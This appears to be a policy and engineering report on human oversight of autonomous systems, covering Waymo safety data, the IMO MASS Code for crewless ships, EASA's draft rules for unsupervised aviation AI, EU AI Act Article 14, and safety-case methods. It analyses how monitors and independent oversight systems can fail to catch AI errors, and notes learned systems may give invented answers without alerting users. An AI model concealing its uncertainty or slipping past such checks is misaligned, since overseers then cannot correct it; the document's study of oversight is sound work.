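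These results are strong for injuries, but Waymo's cars have not driven far enough for a firm conclusion about deaths. About 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. At that rate, one or two people would have died over Waymo's 127 million miles. A fleet would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its death rate is below the national average. Waymo's results are also weak evidence about the safety of other companies' cars, or of its own cars on unfamiliar kinds of road.

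The crash rates measure the cars and their remote helpers together. They include crashes that helpers caused and leave out any that helpers prevented, for instance by guiding a car away from a fire. A company that claims its cars would be just as safe without helpers needs data on what happens when no helper responds. Crash statistics also leave out most of the harm from a bad stop, since a stopped car can delay an ambulance without hitting anything.

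## Ships and the duty to be able to intervene

Under EU rules, the remote operator of a driverless car may order it to stop but may never drive it. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping, expects people to keep more control over cargo ships. Its *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026), adopted in May, provides that every ship it covers should have a human master with the means to intervene, even if nobody is aboard. But a ship far out at sea can lose contact with its master, and must then keep itself and other ships safe without help.

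### Scope, form and timetable

The MASS Code applies to cargo ships covered by SOLAS, the main treaty on the safety of merchant ships, and to the remote operations centres where people monitor or control them. It excludes warships and high-speed craft. IMO has put off the question of passenger ships. *IMO Adopts MASS Code* (Morgan, 2026) considers this pragmatic because passenger ships pose harder safety and liability problems.

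The Code applies to a single autonomous or remote function even when a crew performs all the others, according to DNV's *IMO MSC 111* (2026), a summary from a company that inspects ships and sets technical standards for them. Morgan and Schuler's *IMO Adopts First-Ever Global Rules for Autonomous Ships* (2026) reports that the Code has four degrees of autonomy, but the adopted text contains no such scale. Applicants must instead state, for each phase of a voyage, which functions are autonomous or remotely operated, who or what supervises them, and from where. The FAA's task-by-task method for aircraft is similar.

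The technical part of the Code is goal-based: it sets out what a ship must achieve and leaves the design to the builder. Under the goal of safe navigation, one requirement is that people can override the navigation system, and the override is expected to be simple, immediate and independent of the system it controls. The Code gives very few numbers. It sets no minimum reliability for the connection to shore and no limit on how many ships one operator may handle. Generally, a ship must meet the level of safety expected of a conventional ship, a form of equivalent level of safety, and the country where it is registered (the flag state) decides whether it does.

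Governments have been able to apply the Code voluntarily since 1 July 2026. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), a binding version should follow by July 2030 and take effect in January 2032. Before then, IMO plans a trial phase to collect experience from real ships. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* records that the working group ran out of time to discuss how this phase would work, and that several delegations thought 2036 a more realistic date for binding rules. The committee is due to return to the subject at its next meeting, on 14–18 December (IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026)). DNV notes that IMO can adopt the binding version before the trial phase ends, so the rules could become law before much evidence exists.

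### What people must be able to do

Crew and remote operators who manage an autonomous ship should be able to supervise its systems, understand what they report, check their decisions and override them. IMO adds that they should "always be able and prepared" to take over autonomous functions without putting the task at risk. They should have ample time and enough information to do so, though the Code does not define how much time is ample.

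The master is responsible for the ship's safe operation at all times. A voyage may have several masters in turn, but only one may be responsible at any moment. A new master needs time to understand the ship's situation before taking command. The master may work from a remote operations centre only if no one is on board. Otherwise, the master should be on the ship too.

Remote operators need qualifications at least equal to those of seafarers, whereas the flight coordinators in the FAA's drone proposal would not need a pilot's licence. A centre may run several ships, with a separate staffing document for each and a plan for dividing the watches. Operators must be able to pass one ship's alerts to a colleague. In an emergency, dedicated operators, including the master, should be able to take control until the emergency is over. A master responsible for several ships in the same storm would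 find this difficult. The Code does not forbid giving one master several ships, but a flag state that approved a centre for one ship may have to reconsider when the centre adds a second.

### Whether any function could be fully autonomous

The Code defines an autonomous process as one designed to determine its actions, under specified conditions, without human intervention. In *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (Centre for International Law, National University of Singapore, 2026), Friedman argues that this definition seems to contradict the requirement for human oversight and control. She doubts that any function could be completely autonomous in practice if people must always be ready to take over.

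Friedman worked from a draft of the Code, which she thought required a minimum number of people on board. The adopted version allows remote operators to fill those posts, so a ship can sail with no one on board if its flag state agrees. This weakens one of her supporting points.

Her main objection depends on what "without human intervention" means. A lift runs without an operator, but a technician can still stop it. Software could likewise choose a ship's course unaided while a remote master kept the power to overrule it, which would satisfy both the definition and the duty. But the Code seems to exclude autonomy in the FAA's stricter sense, where the pilot has no means of performing the task. A ship's navigation could at most be what the FAA calls "alternative" automation, with a person to fall back on.

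The objection is harder to answer for fast functions. When a generator fails, software may have to shed electrical load within a fraction of a second to prevent a blackout. People can only choose the settings beforehand, as with electricity grids on land. Taken literally, the requirement that people can always take over would rule out automation that ships already need. IMO could resolve this in the binding version by distinguishing functions that a person must be able to perform from those that a person need only be able to configure and shut down.

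### A master whose office is ashore

Maritime law traditionally assumed that the master was on the bridge. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires each country to exercise effective control over ships flying its flag, and to ensure that each has a qualified master. In *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, published by the Norwegian Centre for the Law of the Sea, Leite Neves da Luz writes that the master's office remains but its location changes. In his reading, the convention does not require the master to command from the bridge.

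Leite Neves da Luz worries more that the person responsible for an autonomous ship will be unable to act than that nobody will be responsible. He calls this inability to act a "capability gap". A master may lack accurate information about the ship, or receive it too late. The division of authority between the master, the centre and the shipping company may be unclear. Investigators also need records to establish whether the master could realistically have intervened, and the Code requires ships to keep such data for at least 30 days.

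This analysis concerns operational responsibility, because the Code does not settle who pays for damage or whether anyone has committed a crime. Leite Neves da Luz wants IMO to use the trial phase to study handovers between centres, poor connections, simultaneous alerts from several ships and attempts to override the software under time pressure. He thinks failed interventions and near misses may be more informative than uneventful voyages, on which nobody has to take over.

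### When the connection fails

The Code requires the connection between ship and shore to keep its full capacity after any single failure. Out of range of coastal networks, a ship will probably need two satellite services with separate antennas and power supplies to meet this requirement. If the connection still becomes too poor, the ship should, where necessary, enter a fallback state, which its designers have defined in advance for when it can no longer stay within its approved limits. This state corresponds to a car's minimal risk condition.

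The Code does not list acceptable fallback states. A ship might slow down, hold its position, anchor or continue along a safe route. Designers must assess the risks of whichever fallback state they choose and be able to test it. The ship may need more than one independent fallback state available at any time. Its power supply and machinery must also keep working when the connection is lost. If the ship goes even further outside its approved limits, contingency plans apply.

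Under the Code, anchors should work automatically or by remote command when a ship is in a fallback state. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Passes Non-Mandatory Safety Code for Autonomous Ships* (2026) explains that this will require new equipment, because crew members now release the claw that secures the chain and work the brake by hand. Such an anchor would be useful near a coast, but most of the ocean is far too deep for anchoring.

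A ship must sometimes reject commands that appear to come from its master. The Code calls for a separate mechanism to end a remote operations centre's control of the ship if attackers take over the centre. The ship then enters a fallback state or another location takes charge. The override that lets a master act immediately could also let an intruder do so, so designers have to weigh the risk of locking out the real master against the risk of accepting an intruder's commands.

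### Intervention on the open ocean

The more reasonable reading of the Code is that people must normally be able to control the ship, and that the ship must protect itself when they cannot. If the master always had to be able to intervene, a crewless ship would fail the requirement whenever its connection dropped, and the Code's provisions on lost connections would have no purpose. Guidance on drones similarly treats a flight as remotely piloted even while the link is down.

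Even with a perfect connection, a remote operator can intervene only in some ways. The operator can start a spare fuel pump, but nobody ashore can replace a broken one, free a jammed rudder or put out a fire that the fixed extinguishers did not. On a crewed ship, engineers do this work at sea. A crewless ship needs enough spare equipment to manage without engineers until it reaches port or a tug arrives, which may take days.

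A common-cause failure could also endanger the ship and cut off its remote master at the same time. Suppose a remote master can recover from 99 of every 100 dangerous failures while the connection works. If one failure in ten also cuts the connection, and the ship cannot recover by itself, the master recovers from only about 89 in 100, and accidents become about eleven times as frequent. The Code's fire rules take account of this problem. Under them, a fire in any one compartment linked to the ship's control should leave the ship either under control or in a fallback state.

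Some delegations at IMO thought the Code did not deal adequately with connectivity. They wanted an analysis of whether networks have enough capacity, and international oversight like that of the maritime distress system. There is little experience to draw on, and Schuler reports that trials have taken place mainly on short routes between ports, where help is closer. In *MASS Momentum* (2026), Kei, a vice president of the ship inspection company ABS, sees the industry moving from fully unmanned ships towards supervised and remotely supported ones.

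### A lost link near other ships

Suppose a crewless cargo ship is heading north at 12 knots, about 22 kilometres per hour, when its link fails. A crewed container ship is six nautical miles away, ahead and to the right, heading west at 16 knots. If neither ship turns or slows, they will collide in 18 minutes. International collision regulations require the crewless ship to keep clear, because the other ship is on its starboard side. The Code gives autonomous ships no privilege over conventional ones.

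A remote master with a working link would have time to study the radar and order a turn. If the link fails, the outcome depends on how the designers programmed the ship. If it holds its course until contact returns, as Alauda's aircraft held its last throttle setting at Goodwood, only the container ship's crew can prevent a collision. The table shows what happens if the ship waits for the link and then turns 30 degrees to starboard to pass behind the container ship.

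| Time spent waiting | Distance between the ships when the turn begins | Closest distance as they pass |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 nautical miles | 1.2 nautical miles |
| 5 minutes | 4.3 nautical miles | 0.9 nautical miles |
| 10 minutes | 2.7 nautical miles | 0.5 nautical miles |
| 15 minutes | 1 nautical mile | 0.2 nautical miles |

These figures assume an instant turn, so a real ship would pass closer. Waiting a minute or two reduces the ship's margin only slightly, but waiting ten minutes removes more than half of it. If the link returned at that point, the master would have eight minutes to understand the situation and act.

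Stopping would also avoid the container ship, which would cross more than two and a half miles ahead if the crewless ship came to rest within a mile. But if a third ship were two miles behind, going the same way at 16 knots, it would reach the stopped ship in about 11 minutes, instead of taking 30 to catch up with the moving one. The third ship's crew must keep clear when overtaking and would probably do so in good visibility. In fog, stopping could create a new danger, and a stopped ship is slow to move out of the way.

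The container ship's crew may meanwhile sound the horn or radio to ask what the crewless ship will do. A remote operator would normally answer through the crewless ship's own radio, but cannot once the link is lost. According to The Maritime Executive, most autonomous navigation systems cannot yet interpret sound signals or radio calls, and the draft Code did not specifically require them to. The adopted version refers only in general terms to all information necessary for safe navigation.

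The ship therefore needs its own working collision avoidance, and the safety case cannot rely on the master to intervene during the encounter. IMO suggests that a ship's approved conditions might cap the number of other ships within six nautical miles. If designers set that cap assuming a person would help with complicated encounters, a lost link could put the ship outside its limits in the middle of traffic. They should base the cap on what the ship can handle alone, or have the ship avoid busy water whenever its connection begins to weaken.

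### The case for requiring a master

A master ashore can be useful even to a ship that needs automatic collision avoidance, because dangers at sea often develop slowly. A disabled ship drifting at two knots toward a coast 40 nautical miles away has 20 hours before it runs aground. In that time a master can try to restart the engines, study the weather and arrange a tow. A remote helper for a car usually has no comparable chance to prevent a crash. The advantage shrinks near ports, where connections are usually better but a ship may be only minutes from running aground.

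People are also useful in situations that the designers did not foresee. The master's role begins before anything goes wrong. Under the Code, the navigation system needs the master's approval to use or change a voyage plan supplied to it. A master can delay departure, choose a quieter route or keep a ship with a failing antenna close to land. The master therefore bears a fair share of responsibility even for a period without contact, provided they knew the risks and had the authority to refuse. The master must also approve any emergency route in advance, because nobody can approve a new one after the link fails.

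Morgan sees accountability as a strong reason for the rule. The Code requires a master who can actually intervene, and flag states must certify the centre from which a remote master works. After an accident, investigators would be able to identify a person, a company and a centre to investigate. This is valuable only if they examine what the master was able to do. Otherwise the rule could turn masters into scapegoats, as Koopman fears for the remote assistants of driverless cars.

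Friedman raises a less obvious legal advantage of keeping people involved. The law of the sea defines marine pollution as something humans cause, so someone could argue that a spill caused entirely by software falls outside the definition. Their involvement could help to avoid that argument, although countries have a separate duty to prevent pollution from ships.

Rescue may be the best reason to insist on a master. The law of the sea obliges countries to require masters to help people in danger, as far as can reasonably be expected, and a crewless ship may be the only vessel within hours of a sinking boat. Marine Link reported in 2025 that IMO had decided crewless ships should be capable of assisting. The Code requires a rescue plan, equipment that works without a crew, safe accommodation for survivors and a way for them to talk to the remote operations centre. Somebody still has to decide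 whether the ship can approach without crushing a raft, and what to do if the survivors are too weak to climb aboard.

The rule that a master must be present whenever people are on board fits this duty badly. Read literally, it would apply as soon as a crewless ship picked up its first survivor in mid-ocean, when no master could get there. IMO presumably did not intend this, since it expects survivors to contact the centre. The binding version could make an exception for them. If the link failed with survivors aboard, nobody ashore could control the ship, and the Code does not specifically require controls that the survivors could use.

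## Europe's proposal for aviation AI that no one supervises in flight

The IMO expects a crewless cargo ship to have a master who can normally intervene, even from an office ashore. EASA is considering aviation systems that would have no such person. In June 2026 it published draft guidance on AI that could carry out an operation with its human user far away or absent. The EU's AI Act requires people to be able to oversee high-risk AI and stop it, so EASA has to explain how a system could meet that requirement when nobody is watching it.

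### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the Act is mainly a design rule, which requires a company that develops a high-risk AI system to build it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, monitor it for anomalies and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output. Finally, they must be able to ignore, override or reverse the output and bring the system to a halt in a safe state.

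An overseer could do all this from a distance. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a paper on penalties and effective oversight, reads Article 14 as requiring someone who can override the system, whether or not that person is present. On that reading, a pilot on the ground with a working radio link could satisfy the article just as a pilot in the cockpit could, but a flight that nobody could override would not comply.

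However, overseers need these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", and oversight must be commensurate with the system's risks, autonomy and context. A manufacturer might argue that a stop button is inappropriate where pressing it would be more dangerous than leaving the system alone. But the wording could also mean that a more autonomous system needs stronger oversight, because it can do more harm before anyone notices. This second reading better fits the article's stated aim of reducing the risks that remain after the Act's other safeguards.

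Article 14 concerns stopping the AI system, not the whole aircraft, which cannot halt in the air. If AI chose the approach path and conventional software flew it, an overseer could switch off the AI and let the conventional software climb away from the runway. If AI did all the flying, stopping it safely would require a second system that could land the aircraft.

The power to override also does little good if people don't use it. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5 percent of the errors they made with AI assistance. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to remain aware of this bias, but awareness may not be enough to prevent it.

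### How the requirement reaches aircraft

The AI Act leaves aviation largely to aviation law, so Article 14 does not apply to aircraft directly. Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that the European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it adopts detailed aviation rules on AI systems that are safety components. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 108* page, this duty took effect on 27 July 2026.

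The Commission must take the requirement for human oversight into account but does not have to apply it, so the Commission and EASA, which drafts the technical rules, can adapt oversight to the conditions of flight. This duty arises only when the Commission adopts new rules, so aircraft already flying did not have to comply in July.

That same month, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act, the aviation regulation and the machinery regulation. Its main effect on high-risk AI was to postpone the obligations for those systems, as the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains. The European Commission's version of the Act marks every passage that the Omnibus changed, and none is in Article 14.

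The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) described the proposed aviation amendments as minor and intended to make the high-risk requirements apply consistently. A commentary on the adopted text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, calls the change a technical correction. Machinery law changed more, because the Commission must now write the high-risk requirements into the machinery regulation, so aviation's indirect route is becoming less unusual.

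EASA has chosen a flexible way to follow that route, using detailed specifications that it describes as soft law. EASA's *MAB Minutes of the Meeting* (2025) records that the agency cancelled a planned "Part AI" in favour of these specifications, which will first cover airworthiness, drones and air traffic services. When France asked about the scope of the AI Act, EASA replied that it wanted aviation-specific rules so that the industry would not have to comply with the broader Act. In practice, EASA's specifications will largely determine what counts as adequate oversight of an aircraft's AI.

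### EASA's levels of AI

EASA classifies an AI system by its relationship with the person who uses it. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) describes four levels.

| Level | What the AI does | What the human user does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to decisions | Has no direct contact with the AI |
| 1 | Supports a person's analysis or decision | Makes the decision |
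| 2 | Takes decisions or actions automatically | Works with the AI and oversees it |
| 3 | Performs operations automatically | Intervenes little or not at all in real time |

Level 3 has two parts. People can override the AI's decisions at Level 3A but not at Level 3B, as Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, explains in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. Level 3B is therefore close to the FAA's "autonomous" category, in which the pilot has no means of performing the task.

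EASA considers the consequences of a failure separately from a system's level when it decides how much evidence to require, because the level does not measure danger. A Level 1 system that gave a pilot the wrong runway length could contribute to a fatal crash, even though the pilot made the decision. A Level 3 system that slowly moved an empty aircraft around a closed apron might do little harm.

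EASA's earlier concept papers covered Level 1 in 2021 and Levels 1 and 2 in 2024. The draft of June 2026, Proposed Issue 03, adds Level 3. EASA's announcement (2026) says the human user may be "either remotely present, or not present during the operation". The draft also covers more kinds of AI, including reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons from an explicit store of knowledge. The draft, which EASA calls a "vector of exploration", does not authorise anyone to fly a Level 3 system.

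This work has taken longer than EASA once expected. Aviation Week's *Certifying Artificial Intelligence Is Key To Automating Air Mobility* reported an earlier plan to issue Level 3 guidance in 2024 and final rules by 2028. Under that plan, which was based partly on what the industry had told EASA, large airliners might fly fully autonomously by 2035. Mitchell now says EASA does not expect to approve any Level 3A system before 2035, and expects the first Level 3B approvals in 2050. These dates are second-hand and probably rough, but they suggest that EASA is preparing for Level 3 systems well before it expects to certify any.

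### Waiting for an alert

*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay that introduces the draft to non-experts, outlines two forms of oversight for Level 3. In remote oversight, a person intervenes only when the system raises an alert. In delegated oversight, an independent system monitors the AI. According to the essay, both are meant to satisfy Article 14. The outline does not specify what evidence EASA would require.

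Remote oversight works only if the system detects the problem and raises an alert, the alert reaches the overseer, and the overseer understands it and acts in time. Suppose the system detects 95% of its dangerous failures, the link delivers 99% of the alerts, and the overseer handles 90% of those that arrive. The overseer then recovers from about 85% of dangerous failures, and would recover from only about 94% even without making any mistakes.

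Detection may be the hardest step for AI that has learned from data. *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, by the European and international pilots' associations (ECA and IFALPA), warns that an AI system at the edge of its operational design domain may invent an answer without making this clear to the user. The system would then raise no alert just when it needs help. A separate check could raise the alert, for example by comparing the AI's estimate of the aircraft's position with data from another sensor.

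Many alerts can also arrive at once, for example after a regional loss of satellite navigation. Waymo's remote helpers had this problem during the San Francisco power cut, but aircraft in flight cannot stop and wait for an answer as cars can.

Whether this arrangement counts as monitoring is debatable. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three ways people can make AI safer: taking over when it fails or reaches its limits, finding errors it has missed, and working with it so well that the two together outperform either alone. Someone who acts only on alerts can take over, but will rarely find an error the system has missed. Remote oversight at least does not depend on continuous watching, which might not help much because, as Bainbridge pointed out, people's attention declines when almost nothing goes wrong.

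### An independent system as overseer

Delegated oversight needs no person during the flight. For example, a cargo aircraft's AI might find the runway with cameras and steer towards it. A separate computer, running conventional software, tracks the aircraft's position with satellite navigation and a radio altimeter. If the aircraft strays too far from the published approach path, the computer disconnects the AI and makes the aircraft climb. The aircraft then flies to an airport where a conventional automatic landing system can take over.

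This computer is an independent monitor, and the most similar existing system is the flight safety system on a rocket. A rocket's system only has to end the flight where the debris will do least harm, but the aircraft's oversight system must keep flying and eventually land, so it needs much of the ability of the system it replaces. The reduction in the accident rate depends on which failures the oversight system fails to detect and which it shares with the AI.

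The table shows what would happen to each of the overseer's abilities in this example.

| What Article 14 asks of an overseer | Who or what would do it |
|---|---|
| Understand the AI's abilities and limits | Engineers, before the flight |
| Watch for anomalies | The oversight system, for anything its sensors can measure |
| Guard against over-reliance | Nobody in flight |
| Interpret the AI's output | The oversight system, by comparing the aircraft's path with fixed limits |
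| Decide not to use the AI | The airline, before take-off |
| Override or stop the AI | The oversight system |

Engineers may still rely too much on the oversight system in this design and accept a weaker AI because they expect it to catch the AI's errors.

A simple oversight system is relatively easy to verify but detects only a few kinds of danger. The one in the example would detect a wrong descent path but not a maintenance vehicle on the runway. A human overseer might notice the vehicle, smoke or an odd remark from a controller without being told to look for them. To match that general attention, the oversight system would probably need AI of its own. It would then be harder to verify, and could make the same mistakes as the system it oversees if engineers trained both on similar data. EASA would have to decide how much of a human overseer's attention the oversight system must reproduce,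 and accept losing the rest.

### Whether delegated oversight is human oversight

Article 14 requires oversight by "natural persons", the legal term for human beings as opposed to companies, and nothing in it suggests that software can be an overseer. Gaube and colleagues also define oversight as a human activity, although they allow technology to support the people who do it.

Article 14 lets developers build oversight measures into the system, which defenders of delegated oversight could cite in support. Remote biometric identification is the only use for which the article requires people to confirm a system's result before anyone acts on it, and two people must normally agree. Other systems can evidently act without a person's approval each time. But the built-in measures are meant to help human overseers do their job. A warning light does this, whereas a computer that makes every decision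 during the flight leaves the overseers nothing to do until the flight is over.

A better defence depends on what "in use" means. If an aircraft is in use only while it is flying, somebody must be able to oversee each flight. If it is in use throughout its service life, engineers could oversee it by studying its flights, changing the oversight system's limits and grounding the fleet when they found a fault. They could understand the AI, override its general behaviour and stop it, though not in time to save a particular flight. This reading is possible, but it fits poorly with the requirement for a stop button or something similar, because that would be a strange way to describe grounding a fleet.

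One of Sharma and Pursiainen's modes of human oversight describes such an arrangement more naturally. In it, people set the goals, limits and rules, and the system acts within them. Sharma and Pursiainen also recommend that an AI system have constraints it cannot override, respond to a human operator and be overseen by competent people. An independent oversight system could enforce the constraints very well, but it would not give the AI a human operator to respond to.

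Delegated oversight is therefore best described as an automatic safeguard that people design and supervise over the life of a fleet. It may be safer than relying on a tired person to press a stop button. If so, EASA could approve it for that reason, because aviation rules only have to take Article 14 into account. Calling the safeguard human oversight would not make it safer, and could lead the public to think that someone can intervene.

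### Meaningful human control

Philosophers have tried to explain how people could control a machine without being able to intervene. The idea of "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. The British campaign group Article 36 promoted the phrase from 2013, and governments took it up in UN talks in 2014. Campaigners thought meaningful control required more than a person at the controls. A soldier who fires whenever a screen shows a target, with no time or information to question it, has little control over who dies.

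The phrase "meaningful human control" spread before anyone had defined it precisely. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a definition with two conditions. The first, called tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. A landmine fails this condition because it explodes whether a soldier or a child steps on it, even though its users may have every reason to spare civilians.

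Their second condition, tracing, is that responsibility for what the system does must lead back to at least one person involved in its design or use. That person must be able to understand what the system can do and that others may justifiably hold them responsible for its effects. A manager who signs an approval with no understanding of the system would not meet this condition, regardless of the signature's legal effect.

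The theory draws on work about free will by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who argued that people can be responsible for an action even if they could not have brought about a different result. In one of their examples, a learner driver called Sally steers a car to the right. Her instructor has a second set of controls and would have turned the car right if she had tried to do something else. Sally could not have made the car go left, but she still guided it to the right for her own reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply a similar idea to machines. To them, it matters whether a machine's behaviour follows human reasons, and a person may not need to be able to change that behaviour at the time.

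On this account, MCAS was under poor human control despite the cutout switches, because it responded to a false reading and neither the pilots nor Boeing's engineers properly understood its effects. A rocket's flight safety system may be under better human control, even though nobody can stop it, if it responds to the danger its designers cared about and the analysts who wrote its rules understand the effects of those rules.

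The same reasoning could support delegated oversight. If the cargo aircraft's AI and oversight system together respond to the reasons people have for flying safely, and informed engineers are accountable for both, the theory could count the aircraft as under human control even if nobody supervises it in flight.

The obvious objection is that this allows people to have control when no one can act. Suppose the AI mistakes a lit road for the runway and the oversight system, which has lost its satellite signal, does not correct it. An engineer watching the camera image can see the mistake but cannot send a command. It is odd to say that people control the aircraft at that moment. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could consistently reply that the aircraft is no longer under meaningful human control because it has stopped responding to the relevant facts, but this would not help the people on board.

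Nobody can directly observe that a system will respond to the right reasons in every situation it may meet. Engineers have to infer this from tests, which may omit the situation that causes a crash. A person who can intervene offers some protection when the engineers are wrong, if that person notices in time. The theory gives good reasons not to treat a stop button as proof of control, but the button still has value. Designers who remove it need stronger evidence that the system responds to the right reasons.

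Tracing raises another problem for AI that learns from data, because an engineer may know how the system performed in millions of simulated landings but be unable to explain why it chose a particular path. The theory requires only that somebody can understand the system's abilities and likely effects, so test results might be enough. But an engineer could then be held responsible, years after leaving the project, for a decision that nobody can explain. Moving responsibility from a pilot to an engineer therefore doesn't by itself prevent scapegoating.

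Human reasons can also conflict. An airline may want an aircraft to continue to its destination to avoid the cost of a diversion, while a sick passenger needs to land at once. A captain has the legal authority to decide between them. In the World Economic Forum's *AI in aviation* (2026), Eding Yi, an academic at the University of Hong Kong, asks what authority an air taxi would have to choose a new route when circumstances change, and argues that regulators need to define that authority as well as certify the machine. A safety case cannot show that an AI system responds to the right reasons until someone decides which reasons should prevail.

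### What pilots and other professionals think

The consultation on Proposed Issue 03 closed on 12 August 2026, and EASA does not appear to have published the comments it received. Two pilots' associations, ECA and IFALPA, had already taken a position that rules out Level 3. They want AI to offer a pilot options, with an explanation and a measure of confidence. The pilot would choose an option and start any action, and could override any automation that uses the AI's output. Read literally, their position also excludes many Level 2 systems, because AI at that level can act automatically.

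The associations' main argument is that as long as pilots answer for the outcome of a decision, they should have enough control and understanding to influence it. This is a strong argument against making a pilot responsible for an AI system that the pilot cannot override. It is weaker against a Level 3B system with no pilot, because the law could make the airline or the manufacturer responsible instead. Against such a system, the associations have to rely on their other claim, that human creativity and intuition remain essential when something unexpected happens. Pilots have improvised successfully, but nobody has measured how often they prevent accidents that no designer foresaw.

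The European Cockpit Association's *Safeguarding Pilot Authority as a Cornerstone of Air Transport Safety* describes the airline pilot as the system's "safety conscience" and stresses the pilot's independence in making decisions. A captain can refuse to depart in bad weather even if the delay costs the airline money. An oversight system would apply only the limits that its makers and regulators had set. It could be stricter than a captain under commercial pressure, because software can't be intimidated, but an airline might press the manufacturer to relax the limits for the whole fleet. EASA would therefore need to control changes to those limits as carefully as the original design.

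Aviation staff more broadly are cautious but not uniformly opposed. EASA (2025) surveyed them about eight hypothetical uses of AI, and their average acceptance was 4.4 out of 7. About two-thirds rejected at least one use. That could happen if only about one person in eight rejected any given use and their objections were unrelated. If the same people tended to reject several uses, the typical rejection rate per use would be higher. Respondents also worried that human skills would decline, which matters most at Levels 2 and 3A, where people may still have to take over.

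### The state of the rules

EASA's formal rulemaking has not yet reached Level 3. Its first proposal, published in November 2025, covers only Levels 1 and 2, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. EASA's *Terms of Reference for rulemaking task RMT.0742* bases the work on the 2024 concept paper, which also stops at Level 2. The proposal was open for comment for three months, and EASA had not yet published its replies as of 10 September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal, which will connect the general AI requirements to the existing rules for each area of aviation, was also still to come.

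The proposed framework would restrict even AI systems that a human oversees. EASA told Halldale that it would initially limit how critical an AI system's function may be. It would also prohibit safety-related AI from learning during operation. Developers could retrain a system on the ground, then install the new version through a controlled process. Between approved versions, an aircraft's behaviour would therefore not drift from what engineers had tested.

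At the November 2025 meeting, Cyprus asked whether rules completed in 2027 would already be out of date. EASA replied that it was trying to speed up the work and meanwhile issuing special conditions, which are requirements for particular projects that existing rules do not cover. A company seeking approval for a Level 3 system before general rules exist would probably need such conditions. EASA could then test delegated oversight on a limited operation, such as cargo flights over water, before deciding whether to allow it more widely.

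Spain was concerned about training inspectors for AI. EASA answered that its current work was mostly about design and that further training might be needed later. Delegated oversight would increase that need, because inspectors would be among the few people who could find a mistake in the oversight system before a flight depended on it. EASA's September 2026 conference paper advises authorities to ask applicants who remains responsible for a decision under advanced automation, but does not propose an answer.

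## How to write a safety case when no one can step in

If nobody will supervise an aircraft in flight, the people who approve it must be satisfied before take-off that it can operate safely on its own. Two published methods help engineers write the safety case for that approval. SACE, from the University of York, sets out a sequence of tasks and provides a template for the argument that each task should support. UL 4600, a US standard, lists topics that a safety case must address. Neither is specific to aircraft, and most of UL 4600's examples concern road vehicles.

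### The structure of a SACE argument

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026; current version 1.1, July 2026) starts from the claim that an autonomous system is sufficiently safe throughout its life. Half of the argument covers the system within its operational design domain, which SACE calls its operational domain model, and the other half covers what happens outside it. The second half can be short for a crewed aircraft, because the pilot takes over, but it needs its own evidence when there is no pilot.

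Engineers usually draw the argument as a tree of claims, with evidence at the ends of the branches. SACE also marks where they have to justify their confidence in an assumption. For example, a claim that the design deals with every identified hazard gives little assurance unless they can explain why they think they have found the hazards.

The work has eight stages, and engineers return to earlier ones as they learn more.

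| Stage | What engineers do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operating context | Define what the system does by itself, where, and in which scenarios | An office robot's model of its building records which doors are translucent, because its sensors may miss them |
| 2. Hazardous scenarios | Look for decisions that could cause harm | A car enters a roundabout while a cyclist is on it |
| 3. Safe operating concept | Specify how the whole system must behave | A car keeps enough distance to react if the one in front brakes suddenly |
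| 4. Safety requirements | Turn that behaviour into requirements for each part | The distance rule leads to a requirement for the brakes |
| 5. Design | Choose a design and justify it | Different teams develop duplicate components, to avoid repeating a mistake |
| 6. Hazardous failures | Look for harm the chosen design could still cause | Low, bright sun impairs a shuttle's cameras, and it drives too close to a footpath |
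| 7. Operation outside the intended conditions | Show that the system recognises the boundary and stays safe beyond it | Rain turns to snow around a farm robot |
| 8. Verification | Test the system, or prove mathematically that a model of it meets the requirements | A simulation takes its input from real sensors |

In the second stage, engineers examine each decision the system can make by comparing the real situation with what the software has detected. For example, an object may or may not be in a robot's path, the software may or may not have detected it, and the robot can carry on, slow down, go round it or stop. Working through the combinations reveals hazards that arise when no component has broken, as well as the dangers of too much caution. If a car stops at a roundabout for a cyclist who isn't there, the car behind may run into it.

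This analysis covers only the situations that someone has listed. Cruise's engineers could have used it to find the fault in their car's response to a collision, but only if the list had included a person trapped under the car. Hawkins and colleagues accept that nobody can list every scenario on a city street, so they also require engineers to consider how the design will cope with surprises.

### The safe operating concept

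The safe operating concept contains a definition of "sufficiently safe", a set of safety requirements and, where necessary, one or more reduced operating domains. The requirements describe behaviour that an outsider could observe, such as the distance a car keeps from the vehicle in front. Engineers work out how strong the brakes must be once they know more about the design.

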